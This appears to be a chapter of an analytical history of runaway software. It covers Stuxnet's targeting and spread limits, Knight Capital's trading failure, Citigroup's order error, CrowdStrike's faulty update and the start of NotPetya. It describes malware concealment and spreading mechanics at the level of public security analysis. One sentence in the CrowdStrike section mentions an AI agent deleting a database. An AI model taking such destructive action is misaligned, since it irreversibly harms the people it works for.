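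The calculation is crude, as Bekker notes. In effect it multiplies the number of machines by an average loss, and $50 billion spread over 50 million machines is $1,000 each. A message to a mailing list for network operators, *Worst cast worm damage estimates*, gives a range of $52 billion to $103 billion, or roughly $1,000 to $2,000 each for the same number of machines. The total therefore depends almost entirely on two uncertain quantities, and an error in either changes it in proportion. The estimate also covers only the size of such an attack, not its likelihood.

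Some critics thought the figure too low. Weaver and Paxson had counted damage to home computers as zero, and Stuart Staniford, their co-author on earlier work, thought the damage could be "substantially larger". The message to the network operators made the opposite objection, that many companies already rebuild their Windows computers regularly and have budgeted for it. This is a fair point about the cost of one rebuild, but a firm that rebuilds its computers in rotation has staff for only a few at a time. If they all failed on the same morning, it would have too few people to rebuild them, and other firms would be looking for technicians too.

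The same message lists damage estimates from the consultancy mi2g, which the message's author describes as well known but not necessarily well respected. One estimate is $37.1 billion for Sobig, an ordinary e-mail worm of 2003. That is almost three quarters of the $50 billion that Weaver and Paxson thought plausible in the worst case. The two figures probably don't measure the same thing, in which case mi2g's doesn't show whether $50 billion is too high or too low.

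Later events have fallen well short of the worst-case estimate. NotPetya, in 2017, cost about $10 billion by the most common estimate, a fifth of the worst-case figure before adjusting for inflation. CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024 crashed about 8.5 million machines by Microsoft's count, around a sixth of the number in the scenario, but did not destroy them. These comparisons are loose because both figures are worldwide, while Weaver and Paxson estimated losses in the United States alone.

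## 2005–2012: Stuxnet

Slammer and Welchia behaved much the same way on every machine they entered. Stuxnet also spread among Windows computers, but it did almost nothing on most of them because its makers wanted to damage one particular plant, which most researchers take to be the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran. *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (Sanger, 2012), a New York Times article that cites participants in the operation, reports that the US government began the operation under President Bush and that President Obama accelerated it.

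Natanz enriches uranium in thousands of centrifuges, tubes that spin uranium gas at high speed. Pipes connect the centrifuges in groups called cascades. Frequency converter drives set the speed of the motors, and small industrial computers called programmable logic controllers control the drives. Engineers write a controller's program on a Windows computer with Siemens's Step 7 software and load it over a cable. These Windows computers are often not on any network. *W32 Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011), an analysis for the security company Symantec, concludes that the attackers could not count on steering the worm over the Internet once it was inside, so they had to build everything it needed into the worm.

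Stuxnet would install itself on almost any 32-bit Windows computer, whoever owned it, but its payload would change a controller's program only if the controller and the machinery attached to it matched a detailed description.

### Version 0.5 and its successors

Symantec's researchers found the earliest known version, 0.5, only after they had analysed the later ones. In *Stuxnet 0.5*, McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues trace it to at least November 2007, when someone submitted a copy to a public malware-scanning service. The attackers had registered its control servers two years earlier. Version 0.5 spread only by infecting Step 7 project files, in which engineers keep a controller's program. It reached another computer when someone transferred an infected file by USB drive or e-mail. Few people other than industrial engineers have a reason to open such files, so this method of spreading limited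 the worm's reach even without a cap on the number of infections.

Stuxnet 0.5 attacked the valves on centrifuges. It read the labels that engineers had given to valves and sensors and looked for the numbering used at Natanz, where each cascade had 164 centrifuges in 15 stages. It then waited about 30 days, until the plant was running steadily. It recorded 21 snapshots of the normal readings, one second apart, and replayed them to the operators while it closed valves on most of the centrifuges in six cascades at once. McDonald and colleagues' figures for each stage add up to 110 of the 164 centrifuges in a cascade. Gas kept flowing in, and the attackers apparently expected the pressure to reach five times its normal level, but it is unclear whether the attack ever worked.

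The three known later versions, together called 1.x, date from June 2009, March 2010 and April 2010. The makers finished the first twelve days before version 0.5 was due to stop spreading.

| | Version 0.5 | Versions 1.x |
|---|---|---|
| Ways of spreading | Step 7 project files only | Project files, USB drives, shared folders, two flaws in Windows networking, Siemens database servers |
| Controller attacked | Siemens 417 | Siemens 315 |
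| Method of sabotage | Closing valves | Changing the speed of the motors |
| Stop date | 4 July 2009 | 24 June 2012 |

McDonald and colleagues infer from the new method and the more aggressive spread that version 0.5 had not fully met its makers' goals. If so, the makers gave up the strongest limit on the worm's spread because it also made the target harder to reach.

### How the payload recognised its target

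On a computer with Step 7, the 1.x versions replaced the file that Step 7 uses to communicate with controllers. According to Symantec, the replacement passed through 93 of the file's 109 functions and intercepted the other 16, including those for reading and writing a controller's program. An engineer who read the program back would not see the code that Stuxnet had added.

The payload acted only after several checks had succeeded. The controller had to be a particular Siemens model with a particular communications module. The machinery attached to it had to include at least 33 frequency converter drives from two manufacturers, Vacon in Finland and Fararo Paya in Tehran. The drives also had to have been running at between 807 and 1,210 hertz for about 13 days.

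Stuxnet then pushed the drives up to 1,410 hertz for 15 minutes and let normal operation resume. About 27 days later it spent 50 minutes taking them down to 2 hertz and back up to 1,064. After another 27 days it started the cycle again. This comes to about 65 minutes of interference every 53 days, or less than 0.1 per cent of the time.

The slow pace suited the operation, which depended on secrecy because the attackers had to damage centrifuges repeatedly to set the programme back. *A Fierce Domain Stuxnet*, a book chapter, estimates that the worm worked undetected at Natanz for more than a year. Unlike the staff at Knight Capital, operators at Natanz saw normal readings on their screens while centrifuges failed, and had no obvious reason to suspect software.

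### Limits on the spread

The target check was Stuxnet's most elaborate built-in limit, but it applied only to the payload. The worm still installed itself on computers without Step 7, which were no use for sabotage, and looked for further machines from there. The makers allowed this because, to reach a computer that wasn't connected to any network, the worm had to pass through other people's computers and USB drives, and they could not know in advance which ones.

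Stuxnet had two limits on its spread by USB drive. It deleted itself from a drive once that drive had infected three computers, and an infected computer stopped infecting new drives after 21 days. Both rules slow the worm, but neither caps the total number of infections, which depends on how often people share drives. If each infected computer passes the worm to one fresh drive and each drive infects three computers, the number of new infections triples with every generation. The tenth generation after the first computer then has 3^10, or about 59,000, new infections. If only one infected computer in four passes the worm to a fresh drive, each computer causes 0.75 new infections on average and the outbreak dies out.

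The USB rules also did not affect the other ways Stuxnet spread. Inside an organisation, the 1.x versions could copy themselves through shared folders, printer software and other network services, and Symantec's analysis describes no cap on the number of machines they could infect that way.

The stop date was a firmer limit. Stuxnet checked the computer's clock before it installed itself and before it copied itself to a drive, and did neither after 24 June 2012. It could still have spread through computers set to the wrong date, but the rule otherwise ended new infections. The Morris worm had no means of doing this. As with Welchia, though, the makers chose a date too late to affect the main outbreak. The antivirus company VirusBlokAda reported Stuxnet on 17 June 2010, and most of the known spread had happened by that autumn.

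Stuxnet also did not infect a computer if its settings contained the number 19790509, which Symantec thinks was a "do not infect" marker. Anyone who knew about the marker could have protected a machine by adding the number, but Stuxnet's makers, unlike Morris, apparently relied on nobody finding out.

The attackers may also have been able to remove many of the unwanted copies remotely. Stuxnet contained a routine for uninstalling itself, and infected computers with an Internet connection contacted two control servers that could send them any program to run. Symantec saw no sign that the attackers had sent any additional programs, and the servers probably could not reach the computers that mattered most.

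### Twelve thousand infections and a hundred thousand computers

Symantec measured the spread in two ways, and people often confuse the results. One method used a log that Stuxnet carried with it. Each time the worm infected a computer, it added the time and the computer's name and network domain to the log, so a single copy listed every computer on its path, back to the first. By February 2011 Symantec had gathered 3,280 distinct samples, and their logs recorded about 12,000 infections. All of these traced back to ten initial infections at five organisations, each with a presence in Iran.

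The other method was to count computers that reported to the control servers. Symantec began to monitor that traffic on 20 July 2010, and by 29 September it had identified about 100,000 infected computers in more than 155 countries, about 60% of them in Iran. This count misses every computer that could not reach the servers. It also misses later infections in Iran, because new reports from there stopped on 22 August, most likely because Iran blocked the connections. The true number was higher, though nobody knows by how much. *Stuxnet* (2014), an article by the security company Kaspersky, mentions "hundreds of thousands" without explaining where the figure comes from.

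The logs are good evidence of where infections came from but poor evidence of how many there were. They cover about 12,000 infections, roughly an eighth of the number of computers in the server count, and come from whatever samples victims and antivirus companies happened to recover. Dark Reading's *Stuxnet Iran Attack Launched From 10 Machines* reported that more than 100,000 infections went back to ten machines. That may well be true, but Symantec had shown it only for the 12,000 in the logs.

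The logs also show that the worm spread unevenly. The March 2010 version accounts for 69% of the recorded infections, although the attackers released it at only one organisation. They released the almost identical April version at the same organisation in May, but it caused far fewer infections. Symantec suggests that the March copy may have reached a department with looser security, or that the samples are unrepresentative. The March version also had seven more weeks to spread before researchers discovered the worm, which might explain part of the difference.

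### The story of the escape

The best-known account of how Stuxnet got out comes from Sanger's article. According to the article, the worm became public in the summer of 2010 because a "programming error" let it escape from Natanz and travel around the world on the Internet. Sanger gave more detail in an interview reported in WGBH's *Obama's Secret Wars Against America's Threats* (2012). In this version, the worm got onto an engineer's computer when he connected the machine at the plant, and began to spread when he later went online. It did not detect that its surroundings had changed. Sanger said that he and his colleagues had first supposed that intelligence officials released the worm outside, hoping it would get into the plant, but that they "had it backward".

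The infection logs support the idea that Sanger and his colleagues abandoned. *Stuxnet infected Natanz plant via carefully selected targets* (Grooten, 2014) reports that Liam O Murchu of Symantec concluded from the logs that all the infections began outside Natanz. Symantec had kept the five organisations anonymous, but Kaspersky worked out their likely identities from more than 2,000 copies of the worm. Four were Iranian companies in industrial automation: Foolad Technic, Behpajooh, Neda and Control-Gostar Jahed. The fifth was probably Kalaye Electric, which developed Iran's centrifuges. Companies like these could plausibly carry an infected file or drive into the plant in the course of their work.

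The timing also points to a deliberate release. The attackers finished the first 1.x version on 22 June 2009, and it infected a computer at Foolad Technic about twelve hours later. Kaspersky thinks this was too fast for a USB drive to have travelled from the attackers to the company, and it was certainly too fast for the worm to have arrived by accident through Natanz.

Kaspersky traced the largest outbreak step by step. On 23 March 2010 the worm infected a computer, probably a laptop, at Behpajooh. On 24 April it passed to a network that most likely belonged to Mobarakeh Steel, Iran's largest steelmaker, which has many computers and business links with dozens of other firms. Within two or three months it had spread to thousands of systems, and by July this outbreak had reached companies in Russia and Belarus.

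No step in this chain requires a programming error. Symantec describes all of the worm's methods of spreading over a network as local, so a copy could not search the whole Internet for victims as Slammer did. Falliere and colleagues attribute the spread beyond the first organisations to those organisations' work with partners, and suggest that the attackers may have accepted infections elsewhere in order to reach the target. Kaspersky, despite its own evidence, still blames "certain errors or design flaws" but does not identify any. The small outbreak from the April version is also evidence against a coding mistake as the main cause, since almost the same code had spread far more widely in March.

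The logs make an escape from Natanz an unlikely explanation for the worldwide spread, though they don't prove that no copy left the plant. One could have gone in with a contractor and come out with an engineer, and its log would still begin at the contractor. But that log should also contain the names of computers at the plant, and neither company describes finding such a copy. The logs are better evidence than the accounts of Sanger's sources, who may have been repeating what they believed in 2010, before anyone had analysed the samples.

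They also change the estimate of how far Stuxnet exceeded its scope. If the attackers released it at contractors on purpose, the contractors' computers were within its scope. Computers in Russia or Belarus probably were not, because every extra infection gave someone another chance to find the worm.

### Centrifuges and other costs

The usual figure for the damage at Natanz is about 1,000 centrifuges. The Verge Today, summarising the New York Times investigation, reports that the attacks temporarily disabled 1,000 of the plant's 5,000. This number comes from officials of the governments involved, who had an interest in presenting the operation as a success. Iran acknowledged a cyberattack in November 2010, but that does not confirm the number. Version 0.5 targeted six cascades of 164 centrifuges, so a single attack could have affected 984, but its code does not show how many were actually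 damaged.

The effect on Iran's nuclear programme is even harder to establish. McDonald and colleagues compare uranium production at Natanz with the dates of Stuxnet's versions and point to dips in output and periods when the plant produced less from the same amount of gas. Sabotage would cause both, but so could unreliable centrifuges or ordinary operating problems. In 2013, the researcher Ivanka Barzashka argued that the evidence of an impact was circumstantial. Even if the figure of 1,000 is right, how much time the programme lost depends on how quickly Iran could replace the machines.

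Other organisations mostly had to pay for cleanup. Nobody seems to have published a measured total. If removing the worm took $100 worth of staff time per computer, cleaning 100,000 computers would have cost $10 million, but the $100 is a guess to show the scale. Microsoft had to patch four flaws. The attackers had signed parts of the worm with digital certificates belonging to the technology companies Realtek and JMicron so that Windows would trust them. The issuer had to revoke both certificates, although neither company was a target.

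The worm's exposure hurt the attackers. Grooten attributes its discovery to its wide spread, though others dispute this. Within about three months of the first report, researchers had taken over the traffic to the control servers, Microsoft had begun releasing patches and Symantec had published how the worm hid its changes to controllers. Symantec believed the attackers had probably completed their initial attack by then. According to The Verge Today, Obama asked his advisers whether to shut the operation down and, when told it was working, ordered it to continue. Symantec's samples contain no version later than April 2010, so the claim that new attacks followed rests on the officials' account. Copies already inside the plant could also have kept running.

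Another possible harm is that other people learn from a weapon after its release. A worm, unlike a bomb, leaves copies that anyone can study. A handful of researchers at private companies took Stuxnet apart, and intelligence agencies could presumably do the same. Later malware called IRONGATE imitated some of Stuxnet's techniques against industrial control systems, though a different group seems to have written it. Iran also appears to have retaliated in August 2012 with Shamoon, a program that erased disks at the oil company Saudi Aramco. It is uncertain how much of this to blame on Stuxnet, since other governments were developing such weapons anyway. War on the Rocks, describing research on the aftermath of major cyber operations, suggests that fears about unintended consequences may be exaggerated and that the effects may fade.

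### What makes a cyber weapon discriminating

In 2017, the security researchers Steven Bellovin, Susan Landau and Herbert Lin set out two conditions for using a cyber weapon discriminately. The attacker must be able to direct it at explicitly chosen targets, and it must cause as little significant harm as possible to anyone else. An attack can meet the first condition but not the second. For example, an attack on a mail server may hit exactly the chosen machine and still cut off a health ministry that uses the same server.

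A weapon that works without an operator has to compare its surroundings with a description of the target, which requires precise intelligence as well as careful programming. Stuxnet could do this because its makers knew which controllers and drives the plant used and how fast the motors ran. A vaguer description, such as any controller running Siemens software, would have matched factories and power stations in many countries.

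Bellovin, Landau and Lin add that a self-spreading weapon must not cause serious disruption simply by spreading. They judge that the Morris worm and Slammer would fail this test and that Stuxnet would pass it easily. Stuxnet did not need to send thousands of packets a second, and it relied on local networks and USB drives to spread, which kept it from overloading the Internet.

Their description of Stuxnet as carefully targeted to prevent its spread is less convincing, because the worm infected 100,000 computers even though its makers restricted the USB copies. It still satisfies the conditions, which concern significant harm, because a dormant infection causes little. In *A Control Measure Framework to Limit Collateral Damage*, Raymond, Conti and colleagues treat the propagation of a cyber weapon as something to limit alongside collateral damage. This fits Stuxnet better, since its makers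 controlled the damage well but the propagation badly.

The damage outside the target depends on how many computers the worm reaches, what share of them pass the payload's checks by mistake, and how much harm is done at each. Stuxnet reached many computers, but so few passed by mistake that there are no well-documented cases of physical damage outside Natanz. This protection depended heavily on one set of checks. With 100,000 infected computers, an error that wrongly triggered the payload on one in a thousand would have caused about a hundred accidents. If the payload had run on almost every computer it entered, as NotPetya's did in 2017, the same spread would have been a disaster for thousands of organisations with no connection to Iran's nuclear programme.

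## 2012–2024: faulty releases at Knight Capital and CrowdStrike

Knight Capital and the security company CrowdStrike had permission to run their software where they did, unlike the makers of the Morris worm, Slammer and Stuxnet, who put code on other people's computers without permission. Knight was a registered broker sending orders to exchanges, and CrowdStrike was updating a product its customers had bought. Both accidents began with a routine release, and both programs already had the access they needed to do harm.

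### A retired function

Knight accounted for about 10% of trading in American listed shares in 2011 and 2012. The failure occurred in SMARS, an automated router that sent customers' orders to the market. A customer's order, known as a parent order, could be for more shares than any one exchange had on offer, so SMARS split it into smaller child orders and sent them to different trading venues. The router needed a running count of the shares it had traded so that it would stop once the parent order was filled.

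The SEC found that Knight stopped using one of the router's functions, Power Peg, in 2003 but left its code on the servers. In 2005, programmers moved the share counter to an earlier point in the router's code so that Knight could use it for another application. After that, Power Peg could still send child orders, but it no longer stopped when the parent order was full. This did no harm for seven years because nothing called the function.

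Knight wrote new router code to take part in a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to open on 1 August 2012. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and the programmers reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to an order. A "yes" would start the new function on a server with the new code, but would start Power Peg on a server with the old code.

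Technicians began installing the new code on the eight servers on 27 July, a few at a time, but one technician missed the eighth. The staged installation did not reveal the mistake, presumably because no orders carried the flag until the exchange's programme opened.

### The morning of 1 August 2012

The first signs of trouble came at about 8:01 a.m., as SMARS processed customers' orders for early trading. Another Knight system began sending a group of employees e-mails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". It had sent 97 of them by the time the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Following one up could have led staff to fix the eighth server before it made any bad trades.

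When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new programme's orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which sent child orders in rapid succession for each parent order it received. Another part of Knight's order system recorded that the parent orders had been filled, but it could not pass this information to SMARS.

The unwanted shares built up in an account that Knight used for trades its systems could not match to a customer's order. The account also held positions from other sources, so the senior staff who noticed the growth could not quickly tell where it came from.

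At some point the team uninstalled the new code from the seven servers that had it, a natural response to a fault on the day of a release. But Power Peg was still on those servers, and incoming orders still carried the flag, so the seven servers began to fail in the same way as the eighth. The SEC's order does not give the time of this attempt, so it is impossible to say how much of the damage it caused.

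Knight stopped the orders after about 45 minutes, at roughly 10:15. By then it had traded more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. It held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 of those stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares in the other 74 that it would have to buy back.

Four million trades for 212 orders is about 19,000 trades per order, averaging roughly 100 shares each. The SEC (2013) called them four million orders in its press release, but the settlement order counts completed trades, so the number of child orders is uncertain. The loss of $460 million in 45 minutes averages about $10 million a minute, though Knight realised it on the unwanted positions rather than trade by trade. The loss was about 7% of those positions' combined value of $6.65 billion. Each further minute of trading mattered because it left Knight with more shares to get rid of.

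Knight's trading also affected other traders. In 75 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than a fifth of the volume and contributed to price moves of over 5%. In 37 of those stocks, they made up more than half of the volume, and the price moved by more than 10%.

### Limits that could not stop an order

Most of Knight's checks came before the router. The systems that received and managed customers' orders all had controls against mistaken orders, but the 212 orders were not mistaken, and the error arose after they had passed these checks. SMARS itself had a price limit, which kept child orders within 9.5% of the best price in the market. The limit did not apply to orders that, like the 212, arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction. Even if it had applied, it would have allowed any number of trades within that price range.

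The account's $2 million limit was the right kind because it applied to quantity, but it could not block orders. If the unwanted positions grew at a steady rate, they increased by about $2.5 million a second and passed the limit within the first second. A person watching a screen could not have reacted in time. Knight's monitoring tool also fell behind during heavy trading, when staff most needed accurate figures.

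An automatic cut-off set far higher than $2 million would still have prevented most of the loss. At the same steady rate, a $100 million limit would have stopped the router after about 40 seconds, and a 7% loss on that position would have been $7 million. One of Knight's trading groups already had similar cut-offs, which shut down its strategies automatically when their losses passed a limit.

The law already required something similar. The SEC adopted the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010, and most of it applied from July 2011. A broker with direct access to an exchange had to have controls that would prevent two things:

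- orders that took a customer or the firm as a whole past a credit or capital limit set in advance;
- erroneous orders, meaning orders outside sensible bounds on price or size, whether singly or over a short period, and orders that looked like duplicates.

The broker also had to describe its controls in writing and review them regularly, and its chief executive had to certify each year that the controls complied with the rule. The rule required prevention, so a tool that displayed positions after the trades was not enough.

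Knight's compliance department had concluded in 2011 that the firm met the rule. According to the SEC, the staff had mainly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended, without considering what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. A smaller accident in October 2011 might have prompted them to. After a weekend test, one of Knight's desks kept using the test data when real trading began on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that desk's system but did not ask whether its other systems could also send orders by mistake.

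The case was the SEC's first under the market access rule. Knight paid a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of its loss in the accident, and agreed to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. It settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested them. The law firm WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* advised other brokers to study the order closely because the SEC had issued no formal guidance on the rule.

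### Citigroup's mistaken basket

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London broker meant to sell $58 million of European shares but entered an order for $444 billion. Citigroup lost $48 million, about a tenth of Knight's loss, although its error was much larger. The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority traces the order through the firm's systems.

The trader was selling a basket of shares based on a stock index. The order form had one box for the value in dollars and another for the number of index units, each worth about $7,684. The trader typed 58 million into the units box. A field that should have shown the true value was no longer receiving market prices and was using a price of −1 instead, so it displayed −58,000,000. The trader, who was expecting to see 58 million, carried on without checking other fields on the screen that had the correct value.

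At 8:56 a window appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Some came from hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, and the rest came from soft blocks. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the arm of the Bank of England that supervises banks, counts 65 hard blocks. Because of the missing prices, the soft warning about the basket's total value showed only that the value could not be found. The trader overrode all the soft warnings at once. A last window gave the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

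| Stage | Orders remaining | Value remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Entered by the trader | 349 | $444 billion |
| After the hard blocks | 291 | $196 billion |
| After the trading system rejected seven more | 284 | $189 billion |
| After automatic suspensions during trading | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Actually sold | parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The blocks removed more than half of the order before trading began, but the error was so large that the remaining $189 billion was over 3,000 times what the trader had intended. The trader cancelled the order after about 14 minutes. Sales had reached only $1.4 billion by then, largely because the trader had chosen an algorithm that spread them over the whole day. Knight's router did not spread out its orders in this way.

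The trader found the mistake without help from the monitoring teams. At 9:07 a risk screen showed that the desk had sold about $800 million more than it owned, when it should have shown a holding of just over $1 billion. The desk that normally monitored these orders was on leave. The desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders, and its staff were phoning colleagues and checking the news to find out why the market was falling. A second monitoring team e-mailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order. An index of European shares outside Britain fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales, though the FCA writes only that the fall "coincided" with them.

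Both regulators concluded that a hard block on the total value of a basket would have prevented the accident. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, but nobody had added it in London. The London system blocked any single order above $2 billion, which did little to limit the total, since a basket of 349 orders just under that limit would be worth nearly $700 billion. Within two weeks of the accident, Citigroup had cut the limit on single orders to $250 million and added a $4 billion limit on the whole basket. A basket mistakenly entered at up to about 70 times the intended $58 million could still pass the basket limit.

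Citigroup had weakened another control. Its trading system suspended sales of a share if the price had moved too far since the order began. In March 2020, staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15% because markets were volatile at the start of the pandemic, and nobody reviewed it for two years. The FCA found that the 5% threshold would have suspended more of the orders. Citigroup restored it four days after the accident.

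The two regulators fined the firm about £62 million in total. The Prudential Regulation Authority had repeatedly warned the firm about its trading controls since 2018, and considered the failures more serious because of those warnings.

### CrowdStrike's content file

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, monitors a company's computers for signs of an attack. On Windows, part of it runs as a driver in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) explains why security companies do this. A kernel driver can monitor activity across the whole machine, starts before most malicious software does, and is hard for an attacker to switch off. But it can't fail and restart like an ordinary program, so a serious error in the driver crashes the whole computer.

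Falcon received two kinds of update. CrowdStrike installed new versions of the program on its own computers first, then released them to early adopters and finally to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike sent out content files, which described new kinds of suspicious behaviour to look for, separately so that it could respond quickly to new attacks. It did not release these files in stages, and customers could not delay them by staying on an older version of the program. CrowdStrike points out that content files are configuration data, not code, but a bad file could still crash a computer because the driver acted on the data.

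CrowdStrike introduced the fault in February 2024, when it added a way to detect the misuse of named pipes, which Windows programs use to pass data to each other. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the feature's definition listed 21 fields, but the program supplied values for only 20. The mismatch caused no problem while the content files accepted any value in the 21st field, because the driver then did not need to read it. CrowdStrike's 12 automated test cases all accepted any value there, as did the first four sets of instructions it sent to customers in March and April.

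On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out two more sets, one of which did specify what the 21st field should contain. A program called the Content Validator checked the file first and passed it because, based on the definition, it assumed there would be 21 values. On customers' computers, the driver read past the end of its list of 20 values. It treated whatever came next in memory as the address of a 21st value and tried to read from that address, which was not valid, so Windows crashed. The driver did not check the length of the list, a standard precaution that CrowdStrike added six days later.

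CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) lists earlier successful releases as one reason the company trusted the new file. None of those releases had used the 21st field, so their success was no evidence that it would work. Knight's staged installation was uninformative for much the same reason. Both companies had run the faulty part many times, or left it in place for years, without creating the conditions that would make it fail.

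### Seventy-eight minutes and eleven days

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. The fault affected Windows computers with a recent version of Falcon that received the file in that period. A day after the release, Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that 8.5 million computers were affected, less than 1% of all Windows machines. It did not explain how it had reached this estimate. In a later analysis, Microsoft noted that it receives crash reports only from customers who agree to send them, so a count of the reports would have been too low.

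If the estimate is right, the file crashed an average of about 109,000 computers each minute, more than Slammer is known to have infected in its first half hour. A worm has to find each machine and break into it, but CrowdStrike already had a channel to every customer.

Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it, but did little for those that already had it on disk. Falcon's driver loads early as Windows starts, so a computer could crash again before it was able to download a corrected file. heise online's *One year after the Crowdstrike disaster* (2025) reports that many systems needed repair by hand. Microsoft (2024) says it assigned more than 5,000 support engineers to the problem and issued a recovery tool. The repair was slow, but a crashed computer generally keeps its files, whereas an AI agent that deletes a database removes the data itself.

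CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reported that, compared with the week before the release, more than 97% of Falcon's Windows installations were online by the evening of 24 July and about 99% by 29 July. These percentages include computers that never crashed, so they exaggerate how quickly the affected ones recovered. Even so, reaching 99% took nearly 11 days, about 200 times as long as the faulty file was available.

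CrowdStrike's customers bore most of the cost. Parametrix, which sells insurance against computer outages, estimated in *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion directly. About a quarter of them suffered disruption, at an average cost of $44 million. Healthcare companies lost the most in total, about $1.9 billion, and the six airlines on the list lost about $143 million each. Manufacturers lost only $36 million in total. The outage was expensive because the affected 1% of Windows computers included so many that ran hospitals, banks and airports.

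The $5.4 billion figure is a modeled estimate that Parametrix published only five days after the outage. It leaves out all smaller companies and most foreign ones. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) acknowledges that the estimate also omits losses that spread from one company to another. If the model is roughly right about the companies it covers, the worldwide total was probably higher.

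Parametrix expected insurers to pay for only 10% to 20% of the loss, or $540 million to $1.08 billion. Fortune (2024) reported similar forecasts of insured losses, $300 million to $1 billion from the broker Guy Carpenter and $400 million to $1.5 billion from the analytics firm CyberCube. Because these two forecasts cover only insured losses, they can't be used to check the estimate of the uninsured part.

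Dividing $5.4 billion by 8.5 million computers gives about $635 per computer. If both figures are right, the true average must be higher, because the estimate leaves out organisations that owned many of the computers. The $1,000 per machine implied by Weaver and Paxson's worst-case worm therefore looks reasonable, or even low, given that their worm would have destroyed data, which CrowdStrike's file did not.

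### Staged release and automatic cut-offs

CrowdStrike now releases content files in stages. A new file goes first to a small group of computers, called a canary group. If nothing goes wrong for a set time, the file goes to a larger group, or ring, and then to the next. If the company sees crashes or other problems, it withdraws the file before the remaining computers receive it. SecurityWeek reported that Adam Meyers, a CrowdStrike vice president, described this system to a US House subcommittee.

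If CrowdStrike had first sent the July file to 1% of the affected computers and caught the fault there, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. But each stage in a staged release has to last longer than it takes to notice a problem and stop the release. Even with millions of computers failing, CrowdStrike took 78 minutes to withdraw the file. If it had released the file to 1% of computers, then 10% after 20 minutes and the rest after 40, and had still taken 78 minutes to react, every computer would have received the file anyway. Short stages therefore need an automatic cut-off that halts the release when computers in the first group stop reporting.

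Delaying a security update is risky, because an attack as fast as Slammer could be over before the last group is protected. An article published by USENIX, an association for computing professionals, argues that a short delay is usually worthwhile, since faults as severe as this one show up within minutes. For example, CrowdStrike issued the July file to gather data on techniques that attackers might be using, so the last customers to receive it would have lost little by waiting an hour.

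Some faults would pass through every stage of a gradual release unnoticed. At Knight the new code did nothing until 1 August, so spreading the installation over more days would not have helped. Releasing Welchia to a small first group might not have revealed the trouble with its pings. Stopping such faults requires a cut-off that keeps working after the release is complete, such as a limit on the router's total position.

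A cut-off can also stop legitimate work. If Knight had connected its $2 million limit, the account's ordinary contents might have triggered it on a normal day. Citigroup's staff understandably raised their price threshold during the pandemic, when large price movements were common and did not necessarily mean that an order was wrong. But a limit loose enough for an exceptional month may then stay in place for years.

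CrowdStrike also now lets customers set different update schedules for different groups of computers and keep a group on a particular content file, according to IT Brew's *How did CrowdStrike's outage impact IT teams* (2025). Within days of the outage, the University of Alabama decided to install updates on test systems first, then on less important systems, and finally on those it depended on most. Installing updates in stages protects a customer even if the supplier's own staging fails, but it requires staff with time to manage the groups.

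Other changes concern what happens on the computer itself. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* describes a feature that detects when a computer is crashing repeatedly and restarts it in safe mode, a reduced form of Windows, without anyone having to visit it. This could shorten repair by hand, the slowest part of the July accident. In September 2024 Microsoft met security companies to discuss how to release updates safely, according to its *Taking steps that drive resiliency and security for Windows customers* (2024). In 2025 Microsoft previewed a way for security products to run outside the kernel, according to OODA Loop's *Ongoing Lessons from the 2024 CrowdStrike Outage*. With that change, a bad content file could still stop the security product but would be much less likely to crash the whole computer.

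## 2017: NotPetya

On 12 May 2017 a worm called WannaCry began encrypting files on Windows computers and demanding a ransom. It used EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in Windows file sharing. The US National Security Agency had developed EternalBlue, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked it in April. WannaCry infected up to 10,000 computers an hour and caused about $4 billion in losses, according to *NotPetya*, a Columbia University case study (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021). Its victims included FedEx and Britain's National Health Service. The British researcher Marcus Hutchins stopped it by accident the same day, when he registered a web address he had found in the code in order to track the infections. Each copy of WannaCry tried to contact that address first, and quit if it got an answer. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw in March, but six weeks after WannaCry,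 millions of machines still lacked proper updates.

### An update to a tax program

NotPetya began spreading on 27 June and used the same exploit. It got into companies through M.E.Doc, an accounting program that Ukrainian firms used to file their taxes. Steinberg and colleagues write that about a million businesses had the program, 80% of those in the country, though another estimate is 400,000 customers. The attackers reportedly stole an employee's password at Intellect Service, the Ukrainian company that made M.E.Doc, and took advantage of a server that nobody had updated for four years. By mid-May at the latest they had hidden a backdoor in the program's updates, which they later used to deliver NotPetya. As with CrowdStrike's file seven years later, the harmful code came from a supplier that the victims trusted.

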